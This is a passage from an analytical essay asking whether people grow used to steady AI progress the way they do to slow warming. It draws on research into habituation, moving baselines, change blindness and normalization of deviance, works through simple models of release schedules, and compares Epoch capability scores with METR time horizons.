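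The two findings are compatible, because people learn about climate change from many sources besides their own weather. Moore made a similar point to Grist, saying her result means that the experience of weather alone won't convince people, not that nothing will. In a first, simple comparison of counties, she and her colleagues found more belief in climate change where recent weather had been warm relative to the moving baseline, but they called for more work before anyone relies on that link.

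### Showing people a frozen lake

If people lose sight of slow change because they compare each year with the last few, a chart of the whole record might help, but its effect seems to depend on what it shows. In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with 799 participants on how people judge the same warming trend in two formats.

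Participants read about a fictional town with cold winters and a tradition of skating on the local lake. One group saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019. The other saw whether the lake had frozen in each of those winters. The researchers generated both sets of data to correlate equally strongly with time. Everyone then rated how much climate change had affected the town.

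The lake group gave higher ratings, with a Cohen's d of 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54). Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 0.40 means that a random person from the lake group would give a higher rating than a random person from the temperature group about 61% of the time. SciComm Bites' *Graphs that make the frog jump* gives the averages as 7.5 out of 10 for the lake group and 6.6 for the temperature group. With real records from five lakes, the averages were 7.8 and 6.7.

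The effect also held when the researchers drew a trend line through the temperatures, according to Grist. That makes it less likely that the temperature group had simply missed the trend among the scattered points.

A follow-up with 398 people tested one explanation, that seeing a sudden change in the data makes the impact of climate change seem greater. The researchers asked participants whether they saw a clear change in the pattern, and in which year the biggest shift came. In the lake group 73% saw a clear change, compared with 56% in the temperature group, and the lake group agreed more closely on the year. In both groups, people who saw a sudden change also rated the impact of climate change higher. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since people who already thought the impact was large may have been more likely to see a sudden change.

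The researchers call the sudden shift an illusion, but in *Informing the Boiling Frog*, their account of the work, they still recommend yes-or-no displays to journalists and policymakers. Rachit Dubey, one of the four researchers, defended this to Grist, saying "We are not hoodwinking people" and arguing that both graphs show the same trend.

His defence is stronger for the size of the change than for its timing. There is no correct rating, from 1 to 10, of how strongly a town has "been impacted", and somebody who learns that the lake hardly ever freezes now may reasonably consider the end of a tradition a bigger impact than a rise of a few degrees. But whether the change was sudden is a factual question, and the lake graph led more people to get it wrong. The lake group also thought that the temperature itself had risen more. This could be a corrected underestimate or a new overestimate,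 and we can't tell which because a rating of "how much" can't be checked against measured temperatures. Asking both groups to estimate the warming in degrees, or how many of the next ten winters would bring ice, would have settled it.

Jennifer Marlon, a climate communication researcher at Yale who commented on the study for Grist, saw a use for such displays but said they lose some of the data's complexity. That loss could matter a good deal for AI, because the Remote Labor Index also reduces each project to a yes-or-no verdict. Someone who sees only the verdicts might conclude that AI learned to design jewellery overnight and expect the next skill to arrive just as abruptly.

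Liu, Snell and colleagues go too far in saying that their results provide a cognitive basis for the boiling-frog effect. Their participants saw eighty years of data in one sitting and had no chance to get used to the change. The experiments show that one summary of a slow change impresses people more than another, but they don't explain why people who live through such a change stop reacting. They also didn't measure willingness to act, only perceived impact.

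Outside the laboratory, record temperatures can remind people of an older baseline. Hyde and Albarracín (2023), in *Record-breaking heat days disproportionately influence heat perceptions*, matched a survey of 1,605 American adults to local weather data. Whether similar heat breaks a record is partly luck. For example, three days at 100°F in Philadelphia would break no daily records in the first week of July but three in the last. Each record day in a person's county slightly strengthened their impression that heat across the country was worse than in previous years. The average respondent had about seven such days, which together moved their answer by about 0.06 points on a five-point scale. Record days had no significant effect on belief in climate change.

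### A test for AI

The weather research suggests that to conclude people are boiling frogs about AI, someone would have to show both that people remark less on AI developments as they are repeated and that the harm or risk does not fade. The first is fairly easy to show but proves little without the second.

Suppose criminals use AI to imitate people's voices and ask their relatives for money over the phone. In the first year, 1,000 such calls to a town lead to 200 worried posts on social media and 50 victims. Three years later, another 1,000 equally convincing calls lead to only 20 posts. If there are still 50 victims, people are talking less about a danger that is as great as before. But posting less is reasonable if the number of victims has fallen to five because people have learned to hang up and ring the relative back.

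A real study would be harder than this example. A 3°C anomaly is the same size every year, but AI-generated voices improve, so researchers would have to compare incidents with voices of similar quality. They would also need groups with different histories of exposure to AI. Moore and colleagues could compare counties that had warmed by different amounts, but a new AI model reaches much of the world on the same day. Researchers might instead compare occupations that adopted AI in different years, or use countries where a product launched late.

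Counting posts would not be enough to measure worry either. The tenth report of a danger contains little news, so someone as worried as ever might not bother to share it. Among Americans, discussion of climate change and worry about it have even moved in opposite directions. Researchers would do better to ask people how worried they are and record which precautions they take or support.

Harm is much harder to measure when it is feared but hasn't happened yet. Mood works as a measure for weather because people become unhappy in the same week that it gets cold. But people could be cheerful for years before an AI-assisted pandemic or a lasting loss of human control over AI, whether the risk was large or negligible, so mood would not be a useful measure of that risk.

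A few years without a catastrophe are only weak evidence that the risk is low. If the chance of a catastrophe were 2% a year, there would still be about a 90% chance of getting through five years without one (0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90). Five uneventful years are nearly as likely under a risk that serious as under no risk. Ines, the translator who reasons that an attack would have happened by now if it were easy, has some evidence for her view, but it may be weaker than she thinks.

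When the harm itself hasn't been observed, researchers can track substitutes such as smaller incidents, dangerous-capability tests and expert estimates of risk. Repeating a test on the same tasks can show that a model still gives dangerous help, but not how likely anyone is to use it or whether defences have improved. Expert estimates cover more, but the experts see new models constantly and may have grown used to them too. Researchers could check for this by giving the same evidence to qualified people who haven't followed recent releases and comparing their estimates with the experts'. Higher estimates from the newcomers would be a reason to suspect habituation among the experts, although the newcomers might lack knowledge that justifies the lower figure.

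## How a moving baseline can hide steady growth

Psychologists and sociologists have named several processes, including habituation, that people group together as "getting used to" something. Each leaves different evidence, and only some would make steady growth in AI hard to see.

### Weaker responses and moving comparisons

*Habituation to pain*, a review of pain research, traces the first description of habituation to 1887 and the first list of its features to Thompson and Spencer in 1966. Under a definition that Rankin and colleagues updated in 2009, an animal has habituated if repetition of a stimulus, rather than tired senses or muscles, makes it respond less. Rankin had found a clear case in 1990 by repeatedly tapping the side of a dish of tiny worms, which backed away less as the taps continued.

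Researchers rule out tiredness as the cause of a weakening response by changing the stimulus. According to *Mechanisms of plasticity in a Caenorhabditis elegans mechanosensory circuit*, a new or unpleasant stimulus quickly restores a habituated response, while a tired animal recovers only with time. *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* describes rats that could switch on a light at the front of their chamber. They did so less and less over half an hour, but became more active than usual when the light moved to the rear.

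*Learning in Plants*, a review of whether plants can learn, also reports that habituation develops faster when the stimulus is weak or frequent, as it would be with a stream of small AI releases. The response recovers after a long break. If people had habituated to reports of AI-enabled crime, a quiet year or a new kind of crime should bring back some of their alarm. If it didn't, they might have decided that the danger was small rather than habituated to it.

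Habituation can be sensible. The sensitive plant *Mimosa* folds its leaves when something touches them, which interrupts photosynthesis. *Habituation as optimal filtering* points out that the plant reopens its leaves during rain, even though the drops keep hitting them. This works because the next raindrop is as harmless as the last, but nobody can be sure that the next advance in AI will be as harmless as the ones before it.

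According to Rubin's summary of the psychologist Harry Helson's adaptation-level theory, the effect of a stimulus depends on how it compares with a weighted geometric mean of present and past stimuli. (A geometric mean averages ratios, so the geometric mean of 1 and 100 is 10.) In experiments on adaptation level, a 300-gram weight seems lighter to people who have just lifted 900 grams than to people who have just lifted 90 grams.

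Unlike habituation, a moving baseline can also make the same thing seem worse than it once did. If Ines, the hypothetical translator, went back to her 2024 model, she would find its drafts poorer than she did in 2024. After a month or two with the old model, today's model should impress her again, even though it hasn't changed. Researchers could look for this renewed impression to identify a shift in adaptation level.

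### Missing a change or accepting it

Change blindness can hide a change that would otherwise be obvious. *The hazards of perception* describes an experiment by Simons and Levin in which an experimenter stopped a pedestrian and began a conversation. Workmen then carried a door between the two, and another person took the experimenter's place behind it. Only half of the pedestrians noticed the switch.

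People can miss a slow change even when nothing blocks their view. In *Memory representations during slow change blindness*, Frey, Koenig and colleagues (2024) showed people 20-second videos in which a large central area changed colour over 16 seconds. Viewers easily notice such a change when it is quick, but rarely at this speed. The researchers then covered the area and tested whether people would accept earlier colours as the one they had just seen.

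They concluded that viewers had a precise memory that each new colour overwrote, and a longer-lasting one that was too coarse to distinguish the stages of the change. Comparing the two would not have revealed the change. People's memories of AI might work similarly, with a sharp impression of last week's chatbot and only a vague sense that the ones in 2023 made more mistakes. But an experiment lasting seconds is weak evidence about memory over years.

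A researcher can identify change blindness by showing someone the first and last states side by side. If that person sees the difference at once, they had missed the change rather than dismissed it. Vision scientists use the term more broadly than Papworth and colleagues did in their work on bird memories. Viewers in the colour experiments could know the present colour quite precisely and still be unaware that it had changed.

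People may also notice a change and accept it. Jared Diamond used the term "creeping normality" to describe how people accept a major change that comes in small steps, though they would object if it came suddenly. His example was Easter Island, where he suspected that the forest had disappeared so slowly, over decades, that cutting down the last trees did not seem remarkable. This is a conjecture about people who left no record of what they thought. Testing for creeping normality would require checking whether people accept the same total change more readily when it is gradual than when it is sudden.

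Experiments on dishonesty have compared gradual and sudden change, with conflicting results. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* describes work by Welsh and colleagues, who paid students for solving maths problems and varied how suddenly the rewards increased. They argue that people justify misconduct more easily when it grows gradually. But in the four experiments in *The Road to Bribery and Corruption*, severe corruption was more likely when participants got the chance straight away than when they had started with minor corrupt acts. Both sets of experiments concern people's own conduct, so they provide little evidence about how people react to a technology that others are building.

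Baselines can shift in organisations too. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalization of deviance" for the way an organisation comes to accept departures from its own safety standards. Her main case was the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after a rubber seal called an O-ring failed. Engineers had seen O-ring damage on earlier flights. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, they added a heat-resistant putty, the shuttle kept returning safely, and NASA came to see the damage as an acceptable risk.

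Vaughan, in *System Effects*, explains why the warnings didn't alarm the engineers. A flight with little or no damage often came after one with damage, so they thought they had fixed the problem. If something unprecedented happened, they thought it unlikely to happen again. When damage became frequent, it seemed to them to show that the shuttle was working as predicted. Each review compared the latest damage with what the previous review had accepted, so the limit on acceptable damage could move without anybody deciding to move it.

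Foam had been breaking off and hitting shuttles during launch for years before NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003. A few days after the accident, the programme manager, Ron Dittemore, held up a large piece of foam and said "We were comfortable with it." Vaughan stresses that nobody had hidden or forgotten either problem. Schedules and budgets favoured launching, and senior reviewers depended on the project engineers for their information. NASA did stop flights for threats it considered clear, such as a cracked fuel duct.

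An investigator looking for normalization of deviance in an AI company would need records of its safety decisions over several releases. They would look for a limit that the company loosened step by step, justifying each step by earlier exceptions that ended well. A looser limit alone would not prove this, since better evidence or safeguards might justify it.

### When threats become rarer

People's idea of what counts as a threat can also shift in a way that keeps them worried. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) found that people often widen a concept as examples of it become rarer. In the first experiment, 21 students viewed 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and judged whether each was blue. After 200 dots, the researchers gradually reduced the share of dots from the blue half of the range from 50%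 to 6% for some of the students. By the end, these students called dots blue that they would have rejected earlier.

The same thing happened when threatening faces became rarer in a series of 800 faces, and when unethical proposals became rarer in a series of 240 research plans. In the dot experiments, the effect persisted even when the researchers warned people about the change or paid them to be consistent. The effect is present when people classify the same item differently after the mix of items around it changes.

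If dangerous AI behaviour became rarer, people might start treating milder behaviour as dangerous and stay as worried as before. They would then overestimate the remaining problem, which is the opposite of what the habituation argument predicts.

The effect can also support the argument. When Levari and colleagues made blue dots more common, people became less willing to call an ambiguous dot blue. By analogy, if AI incidents became more frequent and more serious, people might stop counting moderate ones as dangerous. But the researchers tested this direction only with dots, not with threatening faces or unethical proposals.

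They also found the effect whether the number of blue dots fell gradually or suddenly, so a person's standard can move without a gradual change. This fits poorly with the frog story, in which the frog supposedly fails to notice the heat because it rises slowly.

*Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) showed that the effect depends on whether people learn how accurate their answers are. The study repeated the dot task online and analysed data from 51 people. Without feedback, people again widened their idea of blue as blue dots became rare. When told after each dot whether they had been right, they narrowed it instead. One explanation is that people without feedback notice only that they are saying "blue" less often, and compensate, while people with feedback notice how many of their mistakes are false alarms.

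A bank's fraud team gets this kind of feedback because it soon learns which suspicious calls were genuine. People who judge the risk of a catastrophe that hasn't happened get almost none. So as threats become rarer, the two groups' ideas of what counts as dangerous might move in opposite directions.

In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, Albrecht and Spektor add that the effect appears in judgements of women's body size but not of men's. They also describe a 2022 study by Levari that supports an explanation close to Helson's, in which people judge each item by its position among those they have seen. When Levari extended the range of the rare category so that ambiguous items kept their relative position, the effect shrank or disappeared.

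### A baseline that follows capability

People who notice every release could still miss growth if the baseline they compare against keeps moving. A simple equation with invented numbers illustrates how.

Let c be AI's capability, measured in points on a scale with no upper limit, and let b be a person's baseline. Suppose the baseline always moves towards capability, and moves faster when the gap is larger:

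db/dt = (c − b)/T

T is the time the baseline would take to close 63% of the gap if AI stopped improving. In twice that time, it would close 86%. The baseline is in effect an average of all past capability levels that gives recent ones more weight, and T is the average age of those levels, weighted the same way. The gap, c − b, is called felt novelty, meaning how new or surprising current AI seems.

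Suppose capability c grows by a steady g points a year. This growth widens the gap between capability and the baseline b by g points a year, while the baseline's movement narrows it by (c − b)/T points a year. Felt novelty, which is the size of this gap, settles at gT, where the two effects balance. If AI gains 12 points a year and T is one year, novelty settles at 12 points whether capability has reached 50 or 500, so the person can still tell how fast AI is improving but not how much it has improved in total.

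Suppose a person with a baseline of zero first tries AI when its capability is 50. Novelty starts at 50, falls to about 26 after a year and 17 after two, and eventually settles at 12, even though AI keeps improving by 12 points a year. If growth doubled to 24 points a year, novelty would climb to 24, so the person would still be able to notice the acceleration.

If capability c grows exponentially at a continuous rate k, the baseline ends up growing at the same rate but remains below capability. If the baseline is a fixed fraction a of capability, its growth, kac, must equal (c − ac)/T, which gives a = 1/(1 + kT). Felt novelty is the remaining share of capability, kT/(1 + kT).

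If capability doubles every year, k is about 0.69, and with T at one year, novelty is 41% of capability. That is 41 points when capability is 100 and about 328 points when capability is 800. Novelty eventually passes any fixed level at which a person becomes alarmed, so a moving baseline can't hide exponential growth from someone who perceives differences in points.

A moving baseline can hide steady growth if people perceive ratios rather than absolute differences. Weber's law, which *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* dates to 1834, holds that the smallest difference people can notice is proportional to the size of the stimulus. Someone who can barely tell 100 grams from 102 would need about 204 grams to notice a difference from 200. In the example of yearly doubling, capability is always about 1.7 times the baseline, so a person who perceives ratios would find AI equally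 striking every year, however large the gains became.

For that person, steady growth would even look like a slowdown. When capability is 60 and the baseline is 48, AI is 25% better than expected. When capability is 120 and the baseline is 108, it is only 11% better, though the gap is 12 points both times.

Real results can also look different in percentage points than in ratios. On the Remote Labor Index, the rise from 2.5% to 4.17% was less than two points but increased the score by two thirds. The later rise from 15.8% to 17.9% was 2.1 points but increased the score by only 13%. Helson's geometric mean suggests that people judge by ratios, but he was explaining how people judge things like weights, and they may judge an AI agent's success rate on freelance work differently.

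### One large release or twelve small ones

So far capability has grown smoothly, but people experience AI progress through separate releases. To see what difference the release schedule makes, suppose AI gains 12 points a year, T is one year, and people perceive differences in points.

If the whole gain comes in one yearly release, felt novelty eventually settles into a cycle. It jumps to about 19 on release day and decays to about 7 just before the next release. The jump itself is always 12 points. The peak is higher because the baseline still hasn't caught up with earlier releases, which leaves 7 points of novelty to add to the new 12. (In symbols, the peak p satisfies p = pe⁻¹ + 12, so p = 12/(1 − e⁻¹) ≈ 19.)

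With monthly releases of one point each, novelty only moves between about 11.5 and 12.5. It averages 12 on both schedules because, in the long run, the baseline must rise as fast as capability, by 12 points a year, and with T at one year that requires an average gap of 12. Splitting a large release into small ones therefore smooths out the peaks and troughs without making AI seem less new on average.

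If a person becomes alarmed when novelty passes 15, only the yearly release will alarm them. Other thresholds give other results:

| Novelty at which alarm starts | One 12-point release a year | Twelve 1-point releases a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Alarmed all year | Alarmed all year |
| 10 | Alarmed for about 7.7 months a year | Alarmed all year |
| 15 | Alarmed for about 2.8 months a year | Never alarmed |
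| 20 | Never alarmed | Never alarmed |

At a threshold of 10, small releases produce more alarm than large ones, because novelty never drops low enough for people to relax. Frequent releases prevent alarm entirely only if the threshold lies between about 12.5 and 19.

The result also depends on T. With a T of five years, within the two-to-eight-year range that Moore and colleagues found for weather, novelty would eventually vary between about 54 and 66 with yearly releases and stay close to 60 with monthly ones. Both are far above 15, and the release schedule hardly matters. To estimate T for AI, researchers would need data such as how people's ratings of an unchanged model shift as better models appear.

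A single average may also be too simple a model of the baseline. Petrov and Anderson, in *The Dynamics of Scaling*, propose that people compare what they are judging with one of several anchors in memory, chosen partly for its similarity and partly for how recent it is. Experience gradually updates the anchors. Someone with several anchors for AI might usually compare a new model with last month's, but compare it with their first chatbot after seeing an old screenshot. The model could then suddenly seem more novel, even though nothing new had been released.

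### Comparing each model only with the last

A person who compares each model only with the one before it notices far less progress when releases are small. Suppose this person misses any difference under 2 points. With twelve one-point releases a year, AI gains 60 points in five years without their noticing any improvement. If the same progress came in one 12-point release a year, they would notice all five releases.

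The mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce described a similar case in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (1956). His example has 401 cups of coffee, the first with one cube of sugar and the last with five, each a hundredth of a cube sweeter than the one before. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, but someone who prefers one cube to five will care whether they get the first or the last. Luce used such cases to argue that a person can be indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, and still prefer A to C.

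The coffee drinker notices the difference when they compare cups that are further apart. Similarly, a person who tries every other monthly AI release notices the 2-point gains. Someone who looks at AI once a year sees the full 12-point gain, regardless of the companies' release schedule.

Experiments with bread suggest that people don't judge a gradual change only against the previous step. In Sydney, researchers gave some hospital staff bread with 5% less salt each week, until it contained a quarter less than usual. These volunteers were no more likely than a control group to report a difference from one week to the next, but their ratings of the bread's saltiness fell compared with the control group's.

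El Ati, Doggui and El Ati-Hellal (2021), in *A Successful Pilot Experiment of Salt Reduction in Tunisian Bread*, describe larger cuts by 22 bakeries in the city of Bizerte. The bakers removed about 10% of the original salt each month, and 184 customers each tasted one slice without knowing about the cuts. When the bread had 30% less salt, 79% of tasters called it normal. At 40% less, only 3% did. (The title goes on to claim that consumers missed a 35% cut, but nobody tasted bread made to that level.)

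If the customers had compared each loaf only with last month's, the final cut should have seemed about as minor as the earlier ones. It was slightly larger relative to the salt that remained, but hardly enough to explain a fall from 79% to 3%. They were probably comparing the bread with an older idea of normal. But different people tasted each version, and only 37 tasted the last one. Twenty of the city's 42 bakeries had stayed out of the scheme, so customers could still buy bread with the usual salt, which may have kept their baseline from moving. An old AI model that is still available could keep its users' baseline from moving in the same way.

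Even people who see the whole change clearly may not stop. White (2017) quotes a thought experiment by the philosopher Warren Quinn about a "self-torturer", who wears a device that passes electric current through his body. It has settings from 0 to 1,000. He can't feel the difference between one setting and the next, although the pain at the high settings is unbearable. Each week he may turn the device up by one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never turn it down.

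At the start of each week he is also free to try out other settings before the dial returns to where it was, so he knows how the higher settings feel and needs no reminder of life at zero. He keeps turning it up because the next step always pays well and never hurts noticeably more. A company or government could accept each new AI model for the same reason, while knowing how far AI had come. They would need to decide on a stopping point in advance and keep to it, since a better memory would not help them.

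### What the fear about release cycles assumes

The fear is that frequent small releases will keep people calm about progress that would alarm them if it came in larger steps. This can happen only if people's alarm depends on how new AI seems. If they respond instead to how capable AI is, as the bullfrogs in São Paulo responded to temperature, they will become alarmed at about the same level of capability whether progress comes in small steps or large ones.

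Steady growth stays hidden only if the baseline also keeps up with the releases. If people remember the AI of five years ago about as well as last month's, even one-point steps add up to a large gap between what they see and what they are used to. Small steps can hide any amount of progress from people who compare each model only with the last, but this comparison requires following nearly every release. The fear therefore applies more to heavy users and AI researchers than to people who try a chatbot every year or so.

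The threshold for alarm must lie above the novelty that small releases produce and below the peak after a large one. In the example, a modest acceleration would break this condition. If AI gained 16 points a year instead of 12, monthly releases would keep novelty above the threshold of 15, and people who had never been alarmed would become alarmed and stay that way.

Finally, a short period of alarm must be useful. In the example, people worry for less than three months after each yearly release and then calm down, although AI is still as capable as it was on release day. Their worry would help if they used the time to do something lasting, such as passing a law or setting a limit that stays in force. Otherwise they would be no better protected than people who never worried.

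## Whether people experience AI progress as gradual

The moving-baseline model represented capability as a score that rises by some number of points a year. Researchers have no such score for real AI, only substitute measures. The first premise of the habituation argument is that AI improves in steps that are small compared with what came just before. This premise looks strong on one of the substitute measures and weak on another.

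### The same models on two scales

Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one number, much as an IQ test combines different kinds of question. Epoch assumes that a model's score on a benchmark rises with its capability along an S-shaped curve. The score is close to 0% for models far too weak for the benchmark and close to 100% for models far too strong for it, and it rises fastest in between. Because many models have taken some of the same benchmarks, Epoch can use the scores to estimate each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty. Epoch set the scale arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so the scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable. However, Epoch intends a ten-point gain to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale.

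*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of tasks an AI agent can complete. Skilled professionals attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI agent and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human working time. The time horizon is the human working time at which that chance is 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take people two hours, and agents usually finish several times faster than people do.

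The table sets the two measures side by side. (METR estimated the horizons of GPT-4 and GPT-5 with an earlier, smaller set of tasks.)

| Model | Released | ECI | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | 5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150 | 4 hours 53 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155 | 11 hours 59 minutes |

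On a graph, the ECI scores rise in a shallow line, while the time horizons stay near zero for years and then rise steeply. Opus 4.6 came out ten weeks after Opus 4.5 and added about seven hours to the time horizon, more than all earlier AI progress had added. In ECI points, the same step was about a fifth of the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

Epoch's straight line and METR's steep curve show much the same growth, but Epoch's graph counts it in doublings and METR's in hours. When Epoch launched its index, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. GPT-5 is 24 points above GPT-4, or nearly five doublings, which predicts a horizon about 27 times as long. METR's estimates give the same ratio. Progress will therefore seem more or less steady to a person who perceives ratios, and more or less accelerating to a person who thinks about how many hours of work they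 could hand over.

Neither scale is the true measure of AI progress. Epoch warns that other things people care about may not rise in proportion to ECI. METR says its tasks are tidier than most real work, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent can do a day of a professional's work.

Scores on Epoch AI's scale support the premise that AI progress comes in small steps. Epoch lists 13 models that set successive records from September 2024 to June 2026. The average step between them was 2.2 points, and after an early step of 6 points, none was larger than 3.2. The uncertainty range around a score is usually wider than the step that led to it, so even a careful observer could not be sure that each new record holder was better than the last.

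Earlier progress was less even. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts GPT-4 about 7 points above GPT-3.5. GPT-4 then had the highest score for almost a year, until Claude 3 Opus passed it by 0.3 points. The trend was about 6 points a year before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and has been about 14 since. Part of that acceleration may come from the tests, because many newer benchmarks cover mathematics and coding, where reasoning models are best.

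### Steady gains near a threshold

Even perfectly steady improvement can have sudden results. Chess players rate one another with the Elo system, which converts a gap between two ratings into a chance of winning:

P = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is a player's rating minus the opponent's, and a draw counts as half a win. Suppose a chess program starts 800 points below a grandmaster and gains 50 points every year.

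| Year | Rating gap | Program's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −800 | 1% |
| 8 | −400 | 9% |
| 12 | −200 | 24% |
| 16 | 0 | 50% |
| 20 | +200 | 76% |
| 24 | +400 | 91% |

The program improves by 400 points in the first eight years and by another 400 in the next eight. In the first period, it goes from nearly always losing to losing nine times in ten, so the grandmaster has little reason to pay attention. By the end of the second, it plays as well as the grandmaster.

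Real chess programs followed roughly this path. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* looked at the best program on a Swedish rating list each year from 1984 to 2018. It found no jump worth ten or more years of normal progress. The most notable one, in 2008, was worth about four, and part of it came from faster hardware. In the middle of this regular climb, in 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by 3½ to 2½ and made headlines. (Deep Blue was a purpose-built machine and the Swedish list rates programs on standard computers, so the list shows the general trend and not Deep Blue's own progress.)

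In an online note about such thresholds, Zhao writes that during the slow approach, people mistakenly assume that crossing the threshold will take about as long as approaching it did. Zhao gives the example of a grandmaster who wins nine games in ten and a decade later loses nine in ten. This exaggerates the speed a little, because at Zhao's own figure of 50 points a year, the reversal takes about 15 years.

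A similar effect appears wherever success requires many steps in a row. An agent that gets each of ten steps right 80% of the time will finish the whole task about 11% of the time. At 95% per step, it will finish about 60% of the time. If making a weapon required ten such steps, a model that rarely helps could come to help more than half the time after a moderate improvement in reliability.

The Elo formula can also be used to check whether a jump in a score is only a threshold effect. On the Remote Labor Index, the best rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 17.9% the following September, and then to 41.3% in November. If every project counts as an equally strong opponent, the first rise equals about 370 Elo points in ten months and the second about 200 in ten weeks. The steep middle of the Elo curve therefore explains some of the November jump, but progress also seems to have sped up. The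 estimate is rough because projects vary in difficulty and the 2.5% rate represents only six of 240 projects.

People won't necessarily habituate to AI progress just because capabilities improve in small steps. Many who had ignored chess programs for decades noticed when one beat the world champion. But thresholds like this also leave people less time to react than the gradual progress beforehand suggests, and some dangerous ones might be crossed without a public event that draws attention to them.

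### Progress that most people never saw

People who are calm about recent AI progress may have got used to it, or they may never have seen it. Lovely (2025) argued for the second explanation in *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible*. Lovely's main example was o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI announced in December 2024. In June 2023, the best model had barely beaten chance on the hardest set of questions in a test of doctoral-level science. OpenAI's o1 passed human experts in September 2024, and o3 raised the score again three months later. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source software, the top score rose from 4.4% to about 72% in a year. Yet many mainstream news sites did not mention o3 in the weeks after the announcement, and several ran stories suggesting that AI was slowing down.

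Lovely argues that most people had no occasion to notice these gains, because few do graduate-level science or maintain large programs, but they still saw chatbots make silly mistakes. This is plausible, but the evidence concerns news coverage rather than what the public believed. Editors may also have ignored o3 because OpenAI had only announced it, and readers could not yet try it.

The reception of GPT-5 in August 2025 is a better documented case. In *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, a summary of his New Yorker article, Newport found the new model slightly better than its predecessors at some things and worse at others, and asked whether current AI was "basically as good as it’s going to be for a while". He argued that GPT-3 and GPT-4 had improved so much because OpenAI trained larger models on more text. When that approach began to yield less, companies turned to further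 training on particular kinds of task, which he compared to tuning a car instead of building a faster one. He expected this to raise benchmark scores without bringing more large leaps in practical ability.

In *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, published in his newsletter Obsolete, Lovely replied that critics had compared GPT-4 with much older technology but GPT-5 with rival models only a few months old. On one composite of benchmarks, GPT-4 scored 25 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 69. By METR's estimates, the time horizon grew from nine seconds with GPT-3 to five minutes with GPT-4 and 2 hours 17 minutes with GPT-5.

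These figures show the horizon growing slightly faster from GPT-4 to GPT-5 than from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Obsolete concedes that they suggest a relative slowdown, because the horizon grew 33-fold in the earlier period and only 27-fold in the later one. But the earlier period lasted 34 months and the later one 29, so the horizon doubled about every 6.7 months in the first and every 6.1 months in the second. Epoch's index also puts GPT-5 almost exactly on its trend line, at 150.00 against 150.07.

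A different error lay behind one of the articles that Obsolete criticises. A New Scientist writer did compare GPT-5 with GPT-4, but on tests that GPT-4 had already done well on. GPT-3 scored 44% on a general knowledge test called MMLU and GPT-4 scored 86%, so GPT-5 could not have gained another 42 points. This writer had the right baseline and a ruler that was too short. Others measured GPT-5 against the promises of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in which case their forecasts were too high and their memories may have been fine. Only the comparison with recent rivals clearly fits the second premise, and it shows how commentators judged GPT-5, which may differ from how the public did. (Users had complaints of their own, some of them about losing an older model they liked.)

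Results from later models have answered Newport's question. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives OpenAI's September 2026 model an ECI of 166. That is a gain of 16 points over GPT-5 in 13 months, slightly faster than the trend. Newport was right that the gains were uneven, as Astra scores 170 on the mathematics version of the index and 164 on the software version. But he and Lovely largely agreed that progress had moved into technical fields, and disagreed about whether it mattered if ordinary users could not feel it there.

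### Telling invisibility from habituation

People habituate to AI progress only if they first responded to it and that response has since weakened. A retired teacher who has only ever used a chatbot to plan holidays, for example, hasn't habituated to AI's progress in programming, because he never noticed it. Lovely's description of the period after GPT-5 as a "boiling frog situation" therefore doesn't apply to him.

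The simplest way to tell whether people have missed AI progress or habituated to it is to ask them what the best models can do now. Those who missed it will underestimate the models, while those who habituated will describe them correctly and still be calm. A researcher could then show each person a demonstration in a field they understand. Those who missed the progress should be surprised and might also become worried, while those who habituated should recognise the capability and react little. If the surprised people then saw similar demonstrations every month, and reacted less each time while remembering them accurately, the researcher would be watching habituation develop.

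Comparing occupations would help too. If people are calm because AI progress is invisible to them, programmers should be more worried than gardeners, because programmers have watched AI take over much of their work. If people are calm because of habituation, programmers should be calmer than other people who know the same facts, because programmers have had several years of exposure. The comparison would have to account for the fact that programmers also have their jobs at stake and know more about what AI still gets wrong.

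The same person can habituate to AI progress in one field and miss it in another. Ines, the hypothetical translator, has watched AI drafts of manuals improve for two years and may well be used to it. She wouldn't learn from those drafts that AI has started proving theorems, because an AI that gets better at mathematics doesn't necessarily get better at translating manuals. Researchers should therefore ask about several fields separately. The answers also affect what might help, since a demonstration gives new information to someone who missed the progress but is one more repetition for someone who has habituated.

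### ChatGPT and the October 2026 mathematics release

Two events fit poorly with the idea that AI progress is too gradual to notice. In both, the jump that outsiders saw differed from the jump in the technology.

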